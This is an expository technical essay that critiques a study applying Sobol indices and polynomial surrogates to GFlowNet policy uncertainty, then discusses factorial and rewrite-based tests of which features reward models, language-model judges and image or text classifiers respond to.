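Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues apply the whole method described so far to a policy, from an ensemble of uncertain rewards to a Sobol index for each action at each step. Their study was first posted on 24 October 2025 as *Surrogate-based quantification of policy uncertainty in generative flow networks* (Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Manson-Sawko and colleagues, 2025). This version fitted polynomial surrogates to trained policies and mentioned Sobol indices only as something the polynomials would make possible. A short paper at NeurIPS 2025, *Quantifying policy uncertainty in generative flow networks with uncertain rewards*, covered one of its tasks, learning the structure of a causal network. The revised and retitled version makes the indices its main contribution and adds tasks from chemistry, biology and drug design.

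The revision fixes one error. The first version transformed each probability p separately to log(p/(1 − p)) and then used the softmax function to turn predictions back into probabilities. Softmax doesn't reverse that transformation, so probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.60, 0.26 and 0.15. The revised version avoids this by using log-ratios.

Other changes make the evidence weaker, because the revised version uses smaller ensembles and much shorter training.

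| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Policies for fitting, causal network task | 250 (5 variables) | 30 (11 variables) |
| Coefficients per surrogate, same task | 36 | 21 |
| Training episodes, grid task | 20,000 | 400 |
| Training episodes, symbolic regression | 10,000 | 500 |

For the causal network task, the number of policies per coefficient fell from about 7 to 1.4. The networks and training objectives also changed, so the episode counts aren't exactly comparable. But a policy that stops training early generally depends more on its random starting weights, and a decomposition over reward components has no term for that dependence.

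### From a reward ensemble to indices

The task on reaction conditions shows the whole pipeline. Its dataset contains 4,599 measured yields for the Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, which chemists use to attach nitrogen to an aromatic ring.

1. Draw a random 30% of the reactions and train a small neural network, the proxy, to predict yield. Each ensemble member gets its own subset and its own proxy.
2. Apply PCA to the proxies' predictions. Five components hold 30.1% of the variance in the rewards, so five numbers now describe each proxy.
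3. Train one GFlowNet per proxy, with reward proportional to the predicted yield. It chooses a catalyst (4 options), a base (3), an aryl halide (16) and an additive (24), in that order.
4. Pick one sequence of choices, record every policy's action probabilities at each step along it, and convert them to log-ratios.
5. Fit a polynomial of degree 3 to each log-ratio and compute the indices from its squared coefficients.

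Fifty policies supply the data for the fit, and another 100 test it. The GFlowNets learn by minimising the trajectory balance loss,

(log [Z · ΠP_f / (R · ΠP_b)])²

where R is the reward of the finished object, ΠP_f is the probability of the choices that built it, ΠP_b is the probability of taking it apart in the reverse order, and Z is a learned constant. If the loss is zero for every sequence, the policy produces each object in proportion to its reward. Here the order of choices never changes, so each reaction has only one construction and ΠP_b is 1.

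The other tasks follow the same steps with different sources of uncertainty.

| Task | What makes the reward vary | Policies (fit/test) | Components (variance kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction conditions | Reactions used to train the proxy | 50/100 | 5 (30.1%) |
| Protein network | 200 of 853 observations | 30/50 | 2 (38.4%) |
| Molecular design | Molecules used to train the proxy | 30/50 | 2 (47.9%) |
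| Arithmetic with a reward model | 20 of 40 labelled problems | 30/50 | 2 (24.4%) |
| Symbolic regression | Random noise on a known curve | 100/50 | 2 |
| Discrete grid | Reward levels in four zones | 50/100 | 2 |
| Continuous grid | Heights of three reward peaks | 50/100 | 2 |

(All tasks except the first use polynomials of degree 5.)

Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues give three reasons for fitting a surrogate instead of analysing the ensemble directly. A polynomial gives exact indices without sampling noise, it can reveal structure that is hard to see in a small sample, and it can predict what would happen if the reward uncertainty had a different shape. They also argue that computing Sobol indices from the ensemble alone would require computationally intensive integration. Rank-based and binning estimators avoid this for first-order indices by using the existing runs, but their errors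 are large at this ensemble size.

### Comparing the catalyst with the additive

The main result of the reaction task is that D, the total variance of the policy's log-ratios at a step, is 2.5 times as large for the additive (about 179) as for the catalyst (about 71). Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues conclude that a chemist can trust the recommended catalyst but should wait for more experiments before relying on the recommended additive.

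The two steps have different numbers of options, so the comparison depends on how D combines the options within each step. A step with 4 options has 3 log-ratios, and a step with 24 has 23. The supplement's theorem defines D separately for each action, but the results give one number per step.

| If the step's D is | Variance per catalyst log-ratio | Variance per additive log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
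| the average over log-ratios | 71 | 179 |
| the sum over log-ratios | 71/3 = 24 | 179/23 = 8 |

If D is a sum, the typical log-ratio varies three times as much for the catalyst as for the additive, which reverses the conclusion. It would be simpler to measure the share of the 100 test policies that agree on the most probable catalyst, and do the same for the additive. This would avoid the problem, though policies are more likely to agree by chance when there are 4 options than when there are 24.

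The choice of additive would probably look less certain than the choice of catalyst even if the chemistry of both were equally well understood. At the first step, an ideal GFlowNet compares catalysts by the total predicted yield of the 3 × 16 × 24 = 1,152 reactions that use each one. At the last step, the other three choices are already fixed, so it compares 24 single reactions, of which about 7 were in a given proxy's training data. Errors in individual predictions largely cancel in a total over 1,152 reactions, but not in a comparison between two single reactions.

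This argument also raises doubts about the size of D. Even under the more modest reading, a variance of 24 means a standard deviation of 4.9, so the odds between two catalysts typically change by a factor of about 130 from one proxy to another. Totals over more than a thousand predicted yields shouldn't vary that much when all the proxies learn from the same dataset.

Overfitting is a more likely explanation. With 56 coefficients and only 50 policies, the polynomial can pass through every data point, but may need large coefficients to do so. If the 56 polynomial terms behaved like independent normal variables, fitting pure noise of variance σ² would produce a surrogate with a variance of about 10σ². Noise with a standard deviation of about 1.5 in the log-ratios could then produce the entire variance of 24. This calculation uses the tiny fixed penalty given in the supplement. A larger penalty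 chosen by cross-validation would reduce the effect.

Doubling or tripling the ensemble would reduce the surrogate's errors much more than adding seven policies. The supplement attributes the errors to the lack of those seven, because the theorem on ensemble size requires 57. But least squares with 56 coefficients is close to its most unstable at 57 data points, where the expected error without a penalty is infinite under the same rough assumptions. A much larger ensemble was practical, since training an ensemble for this task took about half an hour on one GPU.

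### Robust recommendations and genuine chemistry

Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues interpret the indices as evidence in a debate about this dataset. Chuang and Keiser had shown that a well-known yield predictor relied heavily on substrate identity, which made it hard to tell whether its accuracy reflected chemistry. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues take a low Sobol index for a reaction component as a sign of a genuine chemical signal, and a high index as a sign that the recommendation changes with the training data.

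A Sobol index can't be used to make this distinction because it is a share of the variance. Suppose a policy chooses between two options, and the log-ratio of their probabilities is 0.1z₁, where z₁ is a standard normal reward component. The first option's probability then stays between about 0.45 and 0.55 for 95% of rewards, yet z₁ has an index of 100%. If the log-ratio is instead 2(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₅), each component has an index of only 20%, but the variance is 20 and the first option's probability is often close to 0 or 1, depending on the reward. Robustness depends on the total variance, while the indices describe how that variance splits among the reward components. The indices, including those for interactions, add up to 100% at every step.

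A small D would be better evidence of robustness, but it still wouldn't show that the signal is genuine. Every proxy learns from a random part of the same dataset, so a pattern peculiar to that dataset can appear in all of them. *Position* (2025) decomposes prediction error to argue that bias is as central to epistemic uncertainty as variance. Agreement within an ensemble doesn't rule out a shared bias. The proxies also receive only labels for the four components, with no information about their structure, so they can learn that catalyst 3 gives higher yields but not why.

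Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues point out that the preferred type of catalyst is known to work well with many substrates, which gives some independent support for a stable preference. A chemist would also need to know whether that preference holds outside the 4,599 reactions. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Prediction of Buchwald-Hartwig Reactions* (2025) describes the open datasets as fragmented and narrow, and reports that models often fail on new combinations of substrates and conditions. Retraining on subsets of one such dataset doesn't test for these failures.

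### The protein network and its enormous variance

The second scientific task uses a standard benchmark for causal discovery, the Sachs network, which describes how 11 proteins and lipids in a cell influence one another. The GFlowNet builds a candidate network by adding one directed edge at a time. Its reward is the Bayesian Gaussian equivalent (BGe) score, which measures how probable the observed data are under that network. Each ensemble member uses 200 of the 853 measurements, and the two reward components come from PCA on the members' covariance matrices.

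Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues follow one sequence that adds the 12 edges they take as correct. D stays between about 100,000 and 140,000 at every step. They conclude that 200 observations are too few to resolve the network. The earlier standard deviation of about 30 assumes that D is a sum over the 110 log-ratios. If D is an average, it is above 300, and the odds between two edges would typically change by a factor of more than 10¹³⁰.

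Sampling error in the data is unlikely to explain numbers this large. For normally distributed data, an edge between two variables with correlation ρ raises the log of the score by roughly −(n/2) log(1 − ρ²), where n is the number of observations. The variance of this gain across samples is about ρ²n, or at most about 200 per edge when n is 200. The real measurements may have heavier tails, which would raise the variance, but probably not to 100,000.

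Several other causes are possible:

- *Unfamiliar states.* There are about 3 × 10²² possible networks with 11 nodes, and each policy trained for 3,000 episodes. It may rarely have visited the partial networks on the chosen path, and its probabilities there could be close to arbitrary.
- *Incomplete training.* Jang, Jang and colleagues, in *Pessimistic Backward Policy for GFlowNets*, found that training on too few sequences can leave a large gap between the reward and what the GFlowNet has learned. The policies would then differ by more than their rewards do.
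- *The reference action.* All 110 log-ratios at a step share one denominator. If its probability is almost zero in some policies and not in others, that variation enters every log-ratio. This would also help explain why D is so similar at all 12 steps.

Training several policies on the same 200 observations with different seeds would measure how much of the variation comes from training. Changing the reference action would test the third explanation. Confirming which data the ensemble used would also help, because the main text describes real cell measurements but the supplement has a section on generating the Sachs data from an artificial linear network.

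Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues suggest targeted experiments on particular proteins to reduce the uncertainty. But they created that uncertainty by discarding about three quarters of the data in each run, so the natural first step is to use all 853 observations and see how much disagreement remains.

### Interactions in the two-component tasks

The indices divide the protein network's edges into two groups. Three edges, including Raf→Mek and Mek→Erk, have indices between 0.957 and 0.976 for the second reward component. These edges belong to the MAPK cascade, a chain of proteins that relays signals within the cell. Edges from two other proteins, PKA and PKC, mostly have indices of about 0.93 to 0.95 for the first component.

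The edge PKA→Erk has an index of 0.945 for the first component and 0.670 for the second. These must be total-order indices, because first-order indices can't sum to more than 1. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues place the edge between the two groups and relate this to its role in linking PKA to the cascade. With only two inputs, the total-order indices also determine the other shares of the variance. The interaction accounts for 0.945 + 0.670 − 1 = 0.615, the first component alone for 0.330, and the second alone for 0.055.

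The interaction accounts for more of the variance than both main effects combined. If the other edges' indices are also total-order, the two groups are less distinct than they look. A total-order index of 0.976 for the second component would mean only that the first component alone contributes 2.4% of the variance. The remaining 97.6% could come from the second component's main effect, the interaction, or a mixture of the two.

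The same calculation works for the average total-order indices in Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues' validation tasks.

| Task | Component 1, total-order | Component 2, total-order | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete grid | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Continuous grid | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| Symbolic regression | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Arithmetic with a reward model | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.60 |

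In another small test, a policy chooses among ten reasoning strategies, and interactions account for 45% to 65% of the variance, depending on the step. That fit used data from only 15 policies.

Large interactions could be real, but fitting noise can also produce them. Fitting a degree-5 polynomial in two inputs to pure seed noise, as in the earlier example, gives an interaction share of about 50%. The shares of around 60% are therefore hard to tell from noise without a noise floor. The symbolic regression result is more convincing because its interaction share is well below half, it has the largest ensemble for fitting, and its two inputs are independent and normally distributed by construction.

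In that task, the policy writes an expression one symbol at a time to recover the function sin(x) + 2 − x from noisy values. Slow variation in the noise accounts for most of the disagreement at the early symbols, and faster variation matters more at the later ones. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues attribute this to the later symbols having to separate expressions that look alike but have different values.

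### Molecular design

The reward in the molecular design task approximates a score for how drug-like a molecule is. All five steps offer the same 20 fragments, so D is easier to compare across steps. D is 28.2 at the third step, which Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues call the linker position, about 19 at the two scaffold positions before it, and 14 to 18 at the two decoration positions after it. They say this reverses the usual assumption that scaffolds are robust and decorations fragile.

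The differences are modest for an ensemble of 30. If a single log-ratio is normally distributed, an estimated variance of 28.2 has a 95% interval of about 18 to 51, and an estimate of 19.1 has an interval of about 12 to 35. Combining 19 log-ratios would narrow these intervals, but not by much if the same few policies have the most influence on all 19.

Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues attribute the linker's large D to its geometry, which affects how the later fragments interact. But the drug-likeness score used as the reward combines the balance between solubility in fat and water, molecular weight, hydrogen bonding and structural diversity, none of which depends directly on a linker's geometry. If the score depends only on which fragments are present, the fragment in the third position does not act as a linker.

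The amount of training data is also unclear. The text gives it both as 30% of the possible molecules and as 500 of 3.2 million molecules, which would be about 0.016%.

### A small reasoning task with an uncertain reward model

The task closest to language model training involves a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps instead of only the final answer. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues train small reward models on 20 labelled arithmetic problems, drawn from a pool of 40, and use these models to train GFlowNets that write arithmetic expressions from 17 symbols. The policy is a small recurrent network with no language pretraining, trained for 100 episodes. They describe a test on a full language model as future work.

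The first component, the average reward across problems, accounts for most of the disagreement at early steps, and the second, the spread between problems, matters more later. Multiplying every reward by the same factor doesn't change a GFlowNet's ideal policy, because only the proportions between rewards matter, but adding the same amount to every reward makes the policy's choices more even. The first component could therefore represent a real effect or a change of scale that should have cancelled, depending on how the reward model's score is converted into a reward.

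Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues also find that, at later steps, the policy stops writing with high probability under some reward models and with only moderate probability under others. They propose collecting more labels for the region of reward-model parameters where the behaviour divides. However, a surrogate can by itself produce two peaks in the distribution of the stopping probability. When a policy has two options and the log-ratio of their probabilities is normally distributed around zero, the distribution of each probability has two peaks if the variance exceeds 2. A histogram of the stopping probabilities of the 50 test policies would show whether the two groups exist outside the surrogate.

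Its intervals should contain 95% of the test values, but here they contained 68% on average, so they missed more than six times as often as intended. In a language model project, intervals this unreliable would be unusable for deciding how far to trust a reward model.

### Polynomials, neural networks and Gaussian processes

Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues compare the polynomial surrogate with a small neural network and a Gaussian process on two tasks. They measure the mean absolute error of the predicted action probabilities.

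| Surrogate | Error, reaction task | Error, protein network | Fitting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 0.153 | 0.016 | 0.006–0.026 s |
| Neural network | 0.041 | 0.017 | 0.34–0.69 s |
| Gaussian process | 0.027 | 0.017 | 2–37 s |
| Largest possible error | 0.344 | 0.018 | – |

The calculation in the last row assumes that the error is an average over all the actions at a step. The absolute differences between two probability distributions add up to at most 2, so with 111 actions the average can't exceed 2/111 = 0.018. An error of 0.016 is therefore 89% of the maximum. In the protein task, all three surrogates seem to put most of the probability on the wrong action. This would be expected if nearly every policy puts almost all its probability on one action and the two reward components don't determine which one. The supplement presents the low error as a success and attributes it to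 a sufficiently large ensemble.

On the reaction task, the polynomial's error is 5.7 times the Gaussian process's and 3.7 times the neural network's. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues describe the Gaussian process as comparable in accuracy and the neural network as only slightly better. They emphasise that the polynomial is much faster and has exact indices, but a two-second delay hardly matters after half an hour of training policies. The neural network has no formula for its indices, but pick-freeze can estimate them by evaluating the network a few million times. Computing the indices from the Gaussian process would have been a direct check on the published ones, since the Gaussian process predicts the policies much better than the polynomial does.

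The first version of the study had favoured the polynomial for a different reason. The neural network's predictions often clustered near the mean and varied less than the test policies, which the study counted as a weakness. But predictions should vary less than the policies if the seed and the discarded reward components also affect the policy, because the retained components then explain only part of the variation. A surrogate whose predictions vary as much as the test policies may have fitted noise.

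### Four ways to describe the reward

Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues also compare PCA with three alternatives on the reaction task, using 30 policies for fitting and 50 for testing. Kernel PCA is a nonlinear form of PCA. A β-VAE is a neural network that compresses each reward vector to a few numbers and reconstructs the vector from them, with a penalty that pushes those numbers towards independent normal distributions. The third alternative applies a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network, to bring the distribution of the PCA components closer to normal.

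| Method | Variance explained | Largest correlation | Passes normality tests | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 45.0% | 0.000 | No | 0.995 |
| Kernel PCA | – | 0.000 | No | 0.994 |
| β-VAE | 99.6% | 0.133 | Yes | 0.981 |
| PCA with a normalizing flow | 45.0% | 0.312 | Yes | 0.995 |

The stated reason for preferring PCA in the main text is that its components are independent and normal, but they fail the normality tests in this comparison. Only the β-VAE meets both of the study's conditions, normality and correlations below 0.15. Its 99.6% needs checking on new proxies, because a flexible network may memorise 30 reward vectors. A normality test on 30 values can also miss sizeable departures from normality.

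The share of variance explained by PCA is also optimistic. Five components explained 45.0% of the variance with 30 policies and 30.1% with the 50 policies of the main analysis. The share would probably fall further with more policies, because a larger ensemble reveals more directions in which the rewards can vary.

Coverage was at least 0.98 for all four methods, and Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues conclude that calibration doesn't depend on the choice of embedding. Good coverage therefore can't show whether the inputs are independent, as the formula for the indices requires.

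### The computer-checked statements

According to the revised version, the proof assistant Lean has verified four of five key theoretical properties, but several of the statements printed in the supplement establish very little. The convergence statement is that, for a given positive constant C, degree p and smoothness s, there exists a number no larger than C/pˢ. The same is true of any formula, since the number can be the formula's own value, and the error of a surrogate doesn't appear in the statement. The statement on uncertainty propagation, that there is a positive number no larger than the product of two positive numbers, is equally trivial.

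Two others are real but elementary facts about the softmax function, that its outputs are positive and that they sum to 1. As printed, the fact about the sum is false for an empty list of actions, whose sum is 0, so the supplement probably omits a condition. The fifth statement bounds how far the probabilities can move when the log-ratios change, but its proof still has an unfinished case. The Lean file defines the first-order Sobol index, but none of the printed theorems uses it.

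### How far coverage supports the indices

The study justifies its surrogates mainly by their coverage. In the reaction task, the 95% intervals contained 100% of the test values for the catalyst and the base, 97% for the aryl halide and 77% for the additive. The abstract gives the range as 0.97 to 1.00 "across the dominant steps", which leaves out the additive, even though that step has the largest D and the most consequential finding.

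These figures are marginal coverage, which counts each action separately. Joint coverage is stricter because it requires all the actions at a step to fall inside their intervals. If 24 intervals each had 95% coverage and their errors were independent, joint coverage would be about 29%. Even by the marginal measure, the additive's intervals miss 23% of the time instead of 5%.

Full coverage isn't a sign of accuracy either, because an interval from 0 to 1 contains every probability. Even the right amount of coverage doesn't validate the indices, because someone could ignore the reward components, take the middle 95% of each action's probabilities among the training policies, and get close to 95% coverage on new policies if the ensemble is large enough. The indices depend on how the policy changes with each component, which coverage doesn't measure, so coverage also can't show that the discarded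 70% of the reward variance is harmless.

The surrogate did much worse on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test compared the surrogate's predictions with the test policies and rejected a match for all 47 actions in the reaction task, all 63 in symbolic regression, 24 of 25 on the discrete grid and 17 of 20 on the continuous grid. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues argue that the test is sensitive to any departure from the normal distribution assumed for the inputs, and that coverage is the more practical measure.

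With 100 test policies and a correction for 47 comparisons, though, the test rejects only if the gap reaches about 19 percentage points, so trivial differences don't cause rejections. If the true values were normally distributed and the surrogate's spread was three times too large, the gap would be 24 points and the 95% intervals would contain essentially everything. That matches the failed tests and full coverage for the catalyst and the base. If non-normal inputs caused the failures, the indices would be affected too, because the coefficient formula also assumes normal inputs.

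A negative control, a case where a sound method should find no effect, would test the indices more directly. The most informative control for these tasks would train every policy on the same reward with a different seed, then pair the results at random with the reward components of the original ensemble. Any indices and D computed from these pairs would come from training noise and the fit.

The reaction task allows a better check because it has only 4,608 possible combinations. Adding up a proxy's predicted rewards gives the exact ideal policy at every step without training a GFlowNet. Repeating this for a few thousand proxies would show how much of the variance comes from the reward, and comparing the exact policies with the trained ones would show how much training adds.

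## Measuring which features a trained network responds to

When the inputs are features, each run requires only a single score from the same trained network, so tens of thousands of runs are practical. Producing inputs that differ only in the intended feature is harder.

### A factorial test of a reward model

Pick-freeze sampling is hard to apply to text because researchers can't sample a tone at random and insert it into an existing response. A full factorial design instead sets fixed levels for a few attributes and includes a response for every combination of levels. Four attributes with two levels each require 16 responses per prompt.

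1. Choose prompts whose answers are easy to check, and define two levels for each attribute: a correct or wrong final answer, about 50 or 200 words, plain paragraphs or bullet points, and a neutral or enthusiastic tone.
2. Write all 16 variants for each prompt, preferably in at least two different wordings.
3. Score every variant with the reward model and subtract the prompt's mean score, which removes the arbitrary constant.
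4. Code the two levels of each attribute as +1 and −1. The average of score times code is the attribute's main effect, and the average of score times the product of two codes is the interaction of that pair. Triples and the full set of four work the same way.
5. Square each effect and divide by the sum of all the squares.

The last step works because the codes and their products are orthonormal when every combination is equally common. The squared effects therefore divide the variance as the squared coefficients of a polynomial chaos expansion do.

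Here is a smaller case with only correctness and length. The scores are invented for illustration.

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong | 3 | −1 |

Write s for the score, with the first sign for correctness and the second for length. The formulas, which *PRISM* (2026) also uses to study pairs of instructions to a language model acting as a judge, give

correctness: (s₊₊ + s₊₋ − s₋₊ − s₋₋)/4 = (5 + 5 − 3 + 1)/4 = 2

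length: (s₊₊ − s₊₋ + s₋₊ − s₋₋)/4 = (5 − 5 + 3 + 1)/4 = 1

interaction: (s₊₊ − s₊₋ − s₋₊ + s₋₋)/4 = (5 − 5 − 3 − 1)/4 = −1

The squares are 4, 1 and 1, so correctness has a first-order index of 0.67 and a total-order index of 0.83, and length has 0.17 and 0.33.

Squaring the effects discards their signs, so a reward model that penalised length could have the same indices. The signed effects should therefore be reported with the indices. The four scores are more informative still, because they show that length makes no difference to the score of a correct answer but raises the score of a wrong one by 4 points. A test of length on correct answers alone would find no effect.

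If length raises the score on half the prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, its average effect is zero, even though the reward model responds to length on every prompt. Squaring the effects before averaging them over prompts prevents this cancellation, while squaring the average effect measures only the consistent preference. Subtracting the second quantity from the first gives the interaction between length and prompt. Resampling whole prompts gives confidence intervals for both quantities.

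Two responses with the same four attributes will get different scores because their wording differs. If the variance between such responses is σ² and each combination of attributes has r wordings, this noise adds σ²/(16r) on average to every squared effect. The design has 4 main effects and 11 interactions, so most of the noise appears as interaction, as seed noise does in a polynomial surrogate. With two or more wordings per combination, the analyst can estimate σ² and subtract its contribution.

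The measured effect of a feature also depends on which levels the test compares. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), an ordinary reward model's scores rise with length at first but flatten beyond roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). A test that compares 200 words with 400 could therefore find almost no effect of length, even if the model strongly prefers 50 words to 20.

An analyst may want to test far more than four attributes. *JudgeProfile* (2026), for example, estimates the importance of 87 attributes in the verdicts of language model judges, including internal consistency, humour and the use of analogies. A full factorial design for 87 attributes would need about 10²⁶ variants, so an analyst has to choose a few attributes or test a fraction of the combinations. Testing many effects also produces false positives. With 15 effects in each of 20 kinds of prompt, there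 are 300 tests, and about 15 would pass the usual 5% threshold even if no attribute affected the reward model's scores. *Reward Auditor* (2025) therefore controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of reported findings that are false.

### Edits that change two attributes at once

Writing thousands of variants by hand is slow, so developers usually have a language model do it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) prompts the model to improve one attribute significantly, preserve everything else and then check its own work. The model may still change something else.

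Suppose that the scores in the 2×2 example are averages over many prompts, and that the reward model actually ignores length. It gives 5 to any correct answer and −1 to any wrong one. The rewriter, asked to lengthen a wrong answer, adds a line of working and in two cases out of three corrects the mistake. The average score of the "long, wrong" responses is then

(2/3) × 5 + (1/3) × (−1) = 3

which is exactly the number in the table. The length effect and the interaction both come from the rewriter. No calculation on the four averages can reveal this, but checking the answers in the variants would.

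The analyst should measure every attribute in every variant, using a word count, a count of bullet points, an answer checker and a rating of tone. In a clean design, each measurement changes only when the code for its attribute changes. If the long variants also contain more bullet points, part of the format effect will count as an effect of length.

*DynaCF* (2026) automates some of these checks. It rejects edits that are empty, identical to the original or share too few tokens with it, and it sets stricter limits for mathematics and code, where a small edit can change correctness. Token overlap can't replace an answer checker, though, because changing one digit in a long calculation can make it wrong while leaving nearly all the tokens the same.

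Edits can also change too little. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had a language model rate the quality of rewrites from 1 to 10. Direct rewrites scored 9.38 when they added an attribute but 7.97 when they removed one. The paper's method, which guides the rewrite with evidence from the text, scored 9.60 for additions and 9.32 for removals. If a removal leaves half of an attribute in place, the estimated effect is half as large and the squared effect is a quarter as large.

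Rewriting can itself also change the score. Suppose any rewrite adds 1 point by fixing typos, and enthusiasm adds 0.5. An enthusiastic original with a score of 4 becomes a neutral rewrite with a score of 4 − 0.5 + 1 = 4.5, so enthusiasm appears to lower the score by 0.5. *RATE* (2024) corrects for this by rewriting twice. Rewriting the neutral version to be enthusiastic again gives 5, and the difference between the two rewrites is the correct 0.5. This requires both rewrites to have the same side effects, which is doubtful if adding an attribute works better than removing it.

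*BiasReducer* (2026) instead subtracts the effect of a matched control rewrite from the effect of the attribute rewrite, for verbosity and for emoji and exclamation marks. In a factorial design, the simplest precaution is to rewrite all 16 variants, including the one whose attributes already match the original.

Some attributes can't change independently of others because of what they mean. A longer answer may contain more explanation or only more padding, and *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real content. Experimenters therefore need to define "length" before they edit it. A test that adds repetition measures a weakness in the reward model, while one that adds useful detail may measure a preference that developers want.

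### Evidence from reward models and judges

No one seems to have published a Sobol analysis of a full-size language reward model. The nearest evidence comes from studies that edit responses in controlled ways or split the variance of scores from language model judges.

The editing studies leave little doubt that irrelevant features affect scores. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) found that openly available reward models were notably sensitive to "spoiler" features, which developers don't intend to reward. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) replaces a few influential words with synonyms, repeating this until the reward model gives the higher score to the response it had scored lower. Another of its tests adds a warning to the better answer and a reassuring sentence to the worse one. Such searches look for the worst case, while a Sobol index averages over a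 distribution. A reward model with a tiny index for wording can therefore still reverse a preference after a well-chosen paraphrase.

*PRISM* measures interactions directly, but between instructions to a judge rather than between edits to responses. For each of the 15 pairs of six attributes, it tells the judge to give each attribute more or less weight, in all four combinations. The typical interaction was 0.30 times the typical main effect with mildly worded instructions and 0.34 times with standard wording. If we square these ratios and count two main effects for every interaction, interactions account for about 4% to 5% of the variance. Under a measure similar to a regression slope, the main effects were only 81% as large as the effects of single instructions with mild wording, and 63% with standard wording. Tests of one attribute at a time can therefore overstate the attributes' effects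 when several change together.

Wording and layout can affect a language model judge's scores more than randomness does. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people and made 55 variants of each, changing the order of topics, the formatting or the phrasing but not the plan itself. Three language models scored the variants and scored each unchanged plan five times.

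| Medium- and high-quality plans | 2 people | 3 people | 5 people | 8 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance over repeats | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Variance over variants | 0.59 | 0.84 | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| Difference | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Zheng and colleagues emphasise that the variance over variants is 2.64 times the variance over repeats for groups of eight, but the ratio is about the same for groups of two. If each variant was scored once, the variance over variants also includes the judge's randomness, so subtracting the variance over repeats gives a better estimate of the effect of presentation. For groups of eight, the difference is 0.68, or about 62% of the variance over variants. One of the judges, Gemini-3-Flash, gave the same score on every repeat, yet the variance of its scores across the rewordings was as high as 1.72, so perfect repeatability is not evidence that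 a judge ignores presentation.

An analyst who tests a judge model whose scores are sampled should also score each variant several times. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) collected 50 scores for each response from two small OpenAI models and attributed 44.7% of the variance to differences within the same question. It calls this noise, but its reliability figures imply measurement error of 23% to 42%. Pooling the two judges may explain the gap, because any constant difference between them would count as variation within a question. A reward model that outputs a single number doesn't need repeated scoring, since it always gives the same text the same score.

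Some studies fit a regression to existing responses instead of editing them. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) fits the rewards in three training environments this way, using responses from 11 policies. One judge score explained 65% of the reward variance in one environment and 5% in another. The study then adds text features such as length, formatting and the number of question marks. This kind of regression is quick, but the features occur together in natural responses, so their shares of the variance can't be read as Sobol indices. A linear fit with no product terms also misses interactions.

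The list of factors should contain only features of the input, whatever the method. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) divides the variation in language models' answers to political questions among seven factors. Six describe the prompt, such as its language, its instructions and the order of the options. The seventh is quantization, which stores a network's weights with fewer digits. This changes the model itself, so quantization's share of the variation does not measure how the model responds to features of its input.

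### Image regions, patients and turbulence

Sobol analyses of fixed networks are easier when the inputs are numbers. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) analysed a small network that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. Using 65,536 quasi-random points, they found that blood glucose, body mass index and age had the largest indices. A network trained on only those three and insulin was about 80% accurate, close to the full network's 82.5%, while one trained on the other four inputs was 69% accurate. Retraining is a useful but indirect check, because it tests which measurements carry information about diabetes, and the original network could have used them differently.

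Grouping pixels into regions avoids the problem Miao and Matveev raise, that large image networks have too many input pixels for Sobol indices to be practical. Fel, Cadène and colleagues had already done this in *Look at the Variance!* (2021), dividing each image into an 11 × 11 grid and treating the 121 regions as inputs. They faded each region towards a uniform background by a random amount. With 32 rows, the pick-freeze procedure took 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 passes through the network, and the Jansen estimator gave a total-order index for each region.

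Total-order indices suit images because regions often matter jointly. In one example, the tips of a lynx's ears affected the classification only when an eye was visible. To test the method, Fel and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels first and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. Lower scores are better on this test. On a standard image network, Sobol indices scored 0.121, compared with 0.127 for the leading alternative that also needs no access to the network's internals and 0.235 for random removal. Using only 492 passes through the network worsened the Sobol score to 0.151.

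Sobol indices performed less well on text, the case more relevant to reward models. A word can't be partly removed, so Fel and colleagues kept or deleted each one at random. For a language model that classified film reviews, Sobol indices scored 0.662, or 0.598 with a correction for the direction of each word's effect. Deleting one word at a time scored 0.531, and lower scores are better. The random masks removed about half the words, often including the ones that decided the sentiment. When the masks removed far fewer words, the Sobol score improved to 0.527. The indices describe the network's behaviour on the sampled texts, and half-deleted reviews are unlike any text it will process in use, which is a good reason to test reward models with fluent rewrites.

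The method also works for policies. *Prediction of Extreme Events in Multiscale Simulations of Geophysical Turbulence* (Guan, Amoudruz and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to improve coarse simulations of the swirling flows in atmospheres and oceans. Such simulations can't resolve small eddies, so they need a formula for the eddies' effect on the larger flow. The policy sets a coefficient in that formula based on the enstrophy spectrum, which measures the intensity of rotation at each wavenumber. Higher wavenumbers correspond to smaller eddies.

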